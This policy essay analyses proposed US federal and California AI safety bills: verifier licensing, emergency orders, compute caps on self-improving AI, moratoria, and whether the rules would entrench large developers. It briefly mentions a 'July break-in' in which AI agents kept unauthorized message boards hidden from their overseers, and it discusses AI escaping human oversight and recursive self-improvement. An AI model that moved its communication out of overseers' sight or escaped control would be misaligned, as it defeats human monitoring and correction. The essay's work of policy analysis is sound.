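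A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A research company with almost no revenue could therefore spend $20 billion on AI and stay in the lowest tier, unless it was affiliated with a company that had revenue. Its model could still be dangerous during internal testing, regardless of the company's sales.

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, which must meet minimum federal requirements. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so a company could not satisfy it just by following a framework that was too weak. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time.

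In the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier finds safeguards acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. The same risk would be 1,000 times too high under a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, like the strictest one that Wasil and colleagues suggest.

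Weighing benefits avoids Sunstein's objection that precaution leaves out the dangers of delay. But forecasts of a new model's benefits are very uncertain, and the developer has a reason to overstate them. The bill's definition also leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

A verifier can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. A verifier unsure about a safeguard therefore has a reason to report a problem, much as a drug regulator may delay a safe drug rather than risk approving a harmful one. Officials would write the rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the effect of a bad assessment would depend largely on those rules.

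#### Orders that need a finding

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days, while a final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding, and must withdraw it early if the risk has passed. If officials started with a provisional order and let each order run its full term, they would then need four final orders to keep a model offline for a year.

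At an expedited hearing, the secretary must justify the order, and the developer need not prove that the model is safe. The short terms of the orders and the government's burden of proof protect developers from a mistaken order that nobody gets around to lifting, but they also mean that a dangerous model could return to use because officials lacked evidence or ran out of time.

In the July break-in, for example, Commerce officials could have restricted the model during testing, which a requirement for permission before release would not cover. But they would have had to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the actual damage was small. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, so a verifier who noticed it at the start could have waited until it ended and still met the 72-hour deadline.

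The continuing assessment might have helped more. In the two months before the attack, a verifier with access to OpenAI's records could have found the agents' unauthorized message boards, but only if it knew to look for them or sampled enough transcripts to come across them.

The bill has broader reporting duties than SB 53. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. Its penalties are also larger, up to $1 million per violation per day for most duties and $10 million for defying an emergency order.

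The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new developer requirements on catastrophic risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. According to the bill's summary, this clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have ended its ban on state laws after three years, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no expiry date. If the federal rules proved too weak, states would have to persuade Congress to change them.

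### Federal testing before release

A bill by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closer to a check before release. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would have to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before deploying them. The department would test for weapons uses and loss of control, and use the results to advise Congress on permanent regulation.

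The bill would require testing but set no passing mark, so a developer whose system did badly would still have met its duty by taking part. This is weaker than requiring developers to show that their systems are safe, but it avoids the problem that EPA had with chemicals, because officials could order a test without first having evidence of danger. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That is long enough for several generations of models, so Congress should have plenty of results to consider if the department starts promptly.

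Senators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block model releases. The strictness of such a power depends mostly on what happens when officials do nothing. If developers can't release a model until officials decide, the power amounts to licensing by default. It is much weaker if developers can go ahead when officials don't respond, as drug makers could under the 1938 drug law.

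Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's bills of December 2026

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the first day of their new session, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One bill, which would be triggered by an incident, would make developers criminally liable if their systems escape human oversight. Three others would apply before any incident.

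AB 1, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. Its main addition is independent evaluators who work inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would also strengthen enforcement, treat self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk and lower the threshold for covered models to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

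These evaluators, like the inspectors based at US nuclear plants, could see problems between scheduled audits, and a company could not prepare for their visit. But the inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant missed the hole in its reactor lid, so on-site evaluators are useful only if they know what to look for and have full access.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a company could move from a model its staff understand to one they cannot control before any outsider finishes a review. Becker wants to slow that process before it produces a dangerous model.

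The bill would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power among safety work, research and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. This duty plainly applies from the start, but published accounts disagree about the limits:

- The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes standing rules. Companies would face a cap on the share of computing power they devote to self-improvement and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.
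- The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) says the office could impose such limits only after certain regulatory findings.
- Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists a cap among the bill's requirements. But it adds that the office could set compute limits, delay internal use or require minimum spending on safety only after making findings and reviewing less burdensome options.

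Mowshowitz's summary fits a combination of the two, in which the milder limits would apply from the start and officials would need findings to impose the harsher ones. He lists proportional limits on research, minimum spending on safety and a waiting period as parts of the bill, and says it could lead to full speed limits or even absolute limits on capabilities. The competing accounts are consistent with this combination but do not establish it.

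If SB 27's cap applies from the first day, companies must comply even when nobody has detected a problem, but if officials must first make findings, only the reporting requirements apply until then. A required review of less burdensome options would also resemble the rule that asbestos companies used to defeat EPA's ban in court. AI companies could afford a similar lawsuit, and several generations of models would come out during a two-year case. Legislators could reduce this risk by writing the first limits into the law and requiring findings only to change them.

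SB 11 would go further. Mowshowitz calls it an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, proposed the pause, which would not require a finding of danger or a failed test.

AB 1 and SB 27 have unusually strong backing for new bills. Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both. Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI rules, though not necessarily for every provision. Mowshowitz quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support one or both bills, speaking for themselves rather than for their employers, which would have to pay for compliance.

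### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it entrenches the companies that can most easily afford to comply. A team of lawyers and safety staff is a small expense for a company that spends $10 billion on AI, but it might use up a start-up's budget. On this view, large developers may even welcome rules that keep out competitors.

Mowshowitz replies that the main restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The FRONTIER Act's tiers address the objection more directly. If continuing verification cost $50 million a year, for example, that would be at most 1.5% of what a very large developer had spent on AI over three years, and start-ups would not have to pay for it.

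The objection is stronger against AB 1's lower threshold. More companies train models with 10²⁵ operations than with 10²⁶, and the additional companies are probably smaller. Legislators could keep the low threshold for incident reports, which cost little, and require resident evaluators only at the companies with the most capable models.

SB 27's cap could help the leading company stay ahead of the others it covers, while letting companies outside the cap catch up. If every covered company may use the same share of its computing power for research, one with three times its rival's computing power can use three times as much for research, and the rival cannot catch up by devoting a larger share. Becker says the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, so the company in sixth place would be free to catch up until it joined them.

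### Could developers move the work elsewhere?

A company that dislikes California's rules could move its staff or its training runs to another state. Bonta says California has a particular responsibility to act because the industry is based there. For the same reason, California would lose the most if companies left.

AB 1's duties could be hard to escape if the final text attaches them to sales in California rather than to the location of a developer's headquarters. A developer that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers, and few would do that to avoid having evaluators in the office.

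Limits on internal research are easier to avoid. A company can run its research in a data center anywhere, then sell a later model in California that complies with every rule on release. Enforcing SB 27 against such a company would mean regulating work in other states, which invites a constitutional challenge. Moses notes that the US Department of Justice already has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. A federal law would close the gap between states. The FRONTIER Act's duties, for example, would cover any developer in interstate or foreign commerce.

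A US limit would not bind a developer that operates only abroad. Suppose a foreign rival is six months behind and US limits slow the leading American companies by 20%. If the rival kept its own pace, it would close the gap in 30 months. The United States could use that time to seek an agreement, but a permanent limit on one country's companies would eventually stop protecting anyone. The rival might take longer to catch up if it relied on copying American methods, because there would be fewer new ones to copy.

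This objection therefore applies most strongly to SB 11 and SB 27. It hardly applies to audits, because a company gains little from moving abroad to avoid one, particularly if its customers value the audit.

### Computing power as a measure

Nearly all these rules use computing power as a measure because officials can measure it before a model exists. Capabilities can be tested only after training, and tests can miss some of them. But computing power becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it.

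Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. It would be just as dangerous but would no longer count as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act. Officials must review the bill's threshold at least every two years and choose a level that includes the models that present catastrophic risk, but they may raise the threshold and not lower it, even if such models come to need less computation. AB 1's threshold would still cover this model after three years, but not after four.

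SB 27 would instead use computing power to limit research itself. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps set as a fraction of a company's computing power. Such a cap does not limit the total amount used for research. If a company may use 20% of its computing power for self-improvement and doubles its data centers in a year, it can double that research and still comply. To keep the total constant, officials would have to lower the cap by about 16% every quarter, starting with a drop from 20% to 16.8%. Quarterly reviews would allow this, but only if the office was willing to tighten the cap each time.

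Companies would also have to classify their work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could reasonably record that training as either safety work or research. A minimum share for safety would encourage the company to record it as safety work. Independent evaluators could check that the computers did the reported work, but they would need detailed rules to decide which category a project belongs to.

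Defenders of compute limits can reply that crude measures are common in safety regulation. Speed limits ignore how well each person drives, but they save lives because police can easily measure speed. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, similarly uses tonnage to decide how much data a company must supply. A crude measure works reasonably well when it only determines who must be examined, because the examiner can then consider the details. It causes more errors when it also determines what a company may do.

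### Who would do the audits?

Audits need people who understand frontier models, do not work for the companies that build them and are willing to challenge those companies. Few people meet all three conditions.

The number of evaluators needed may be manageable. If each of Becker's five labs had 20 evaluators, they would need 100 people, while inspecting every AI product would take thousands. Legislators could phase in the duties, beginning with the largest companies. But Becker says his office is still working out what independent evaluation would cost, and a bill that left this unsettled could create an unfunded backlog like the one EPA has had since 2016.

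The FRONTIER Act's schedule is another difficulty. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers, and would then have to examine each applicant's methods, staff and independence. It might license firms that could not do the work if it hurried, but a slow review might leave the largest developers with a legal duty to hire a verifier before any were licensed.

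Auditors' independence may be harder to secure than their expertise. Developers would choose and pay their annual auditors, and an auditor that criticized its clients might lose them. The FRONTIER Act bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other but lets the developer pay for the work. GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. Having officials assign the verifier and collect the fee from the developer would be a stronger safeguard because it would remove the reward for leniency.

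Without skilled and independent reviewers, audits could become an expensive version of the paperwork that failed to prevent the Nimrod crash. They might even do harm if customers and officials trusted a model because it had passed.

### The cost to safe models

The bills differ widely in how much they would delay a model that turned out to be safe. Published frameworks, audits and evaluators inside companies impose costs but do not require a developer to postpone a release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would delay a release for as long as testing takes. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would delay only the model it names, so it should rarely delay a safe one.

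How much SB 27's waiting period would slow progress depends on how much of the research AI does. Suppose a company builds a new model every four months and must wait one month before using each one to train others. If people still do most of the research, they get each new tool a month late, but the delay does not grow, so the rule would have little effect. If each model does most of the work of building the next, every cycle takes five months instead of four, and the company completes 2.4 generations a year instead of three. The rule would then slow progress by a fifth when self-improvement is strong, which is when Becker thinks slower progress is most needed.

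The delay would have more effect as self-improvement sped up, so officials would not have to decide whether dangerous self-improvement had begun. This is attractive in a rule without a trigger. The rule would still slow useful work, such as research on medicines that depends on better models, and its benefit would depend on how people used the extra time. If evaluators spent an extra month testing the model, they could prevent a disaster that an unused month would only postpone.

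A moratorium has no such adjustment. It would stop safe projects along with dangerous ones, so supporters of SB 11 need to believe either that a large share of self-improvement projects are dangerous or that a single failure would be catastrophic. They also need a plan for ending the moratorium. If it ended on a fixed date, companies might resume with no better safeguards than before, but if it ended only when researchers had solved the safety problem, it could last indefinitely.

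Mowshowitz accepts that SB 27 could do harm. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials might apply it badly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But as Moses points out, California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. A bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than a year after Becker introduced it. If recursive self-improvement does arrive within a year, SB 27 would take effect too late unless legislators added an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.
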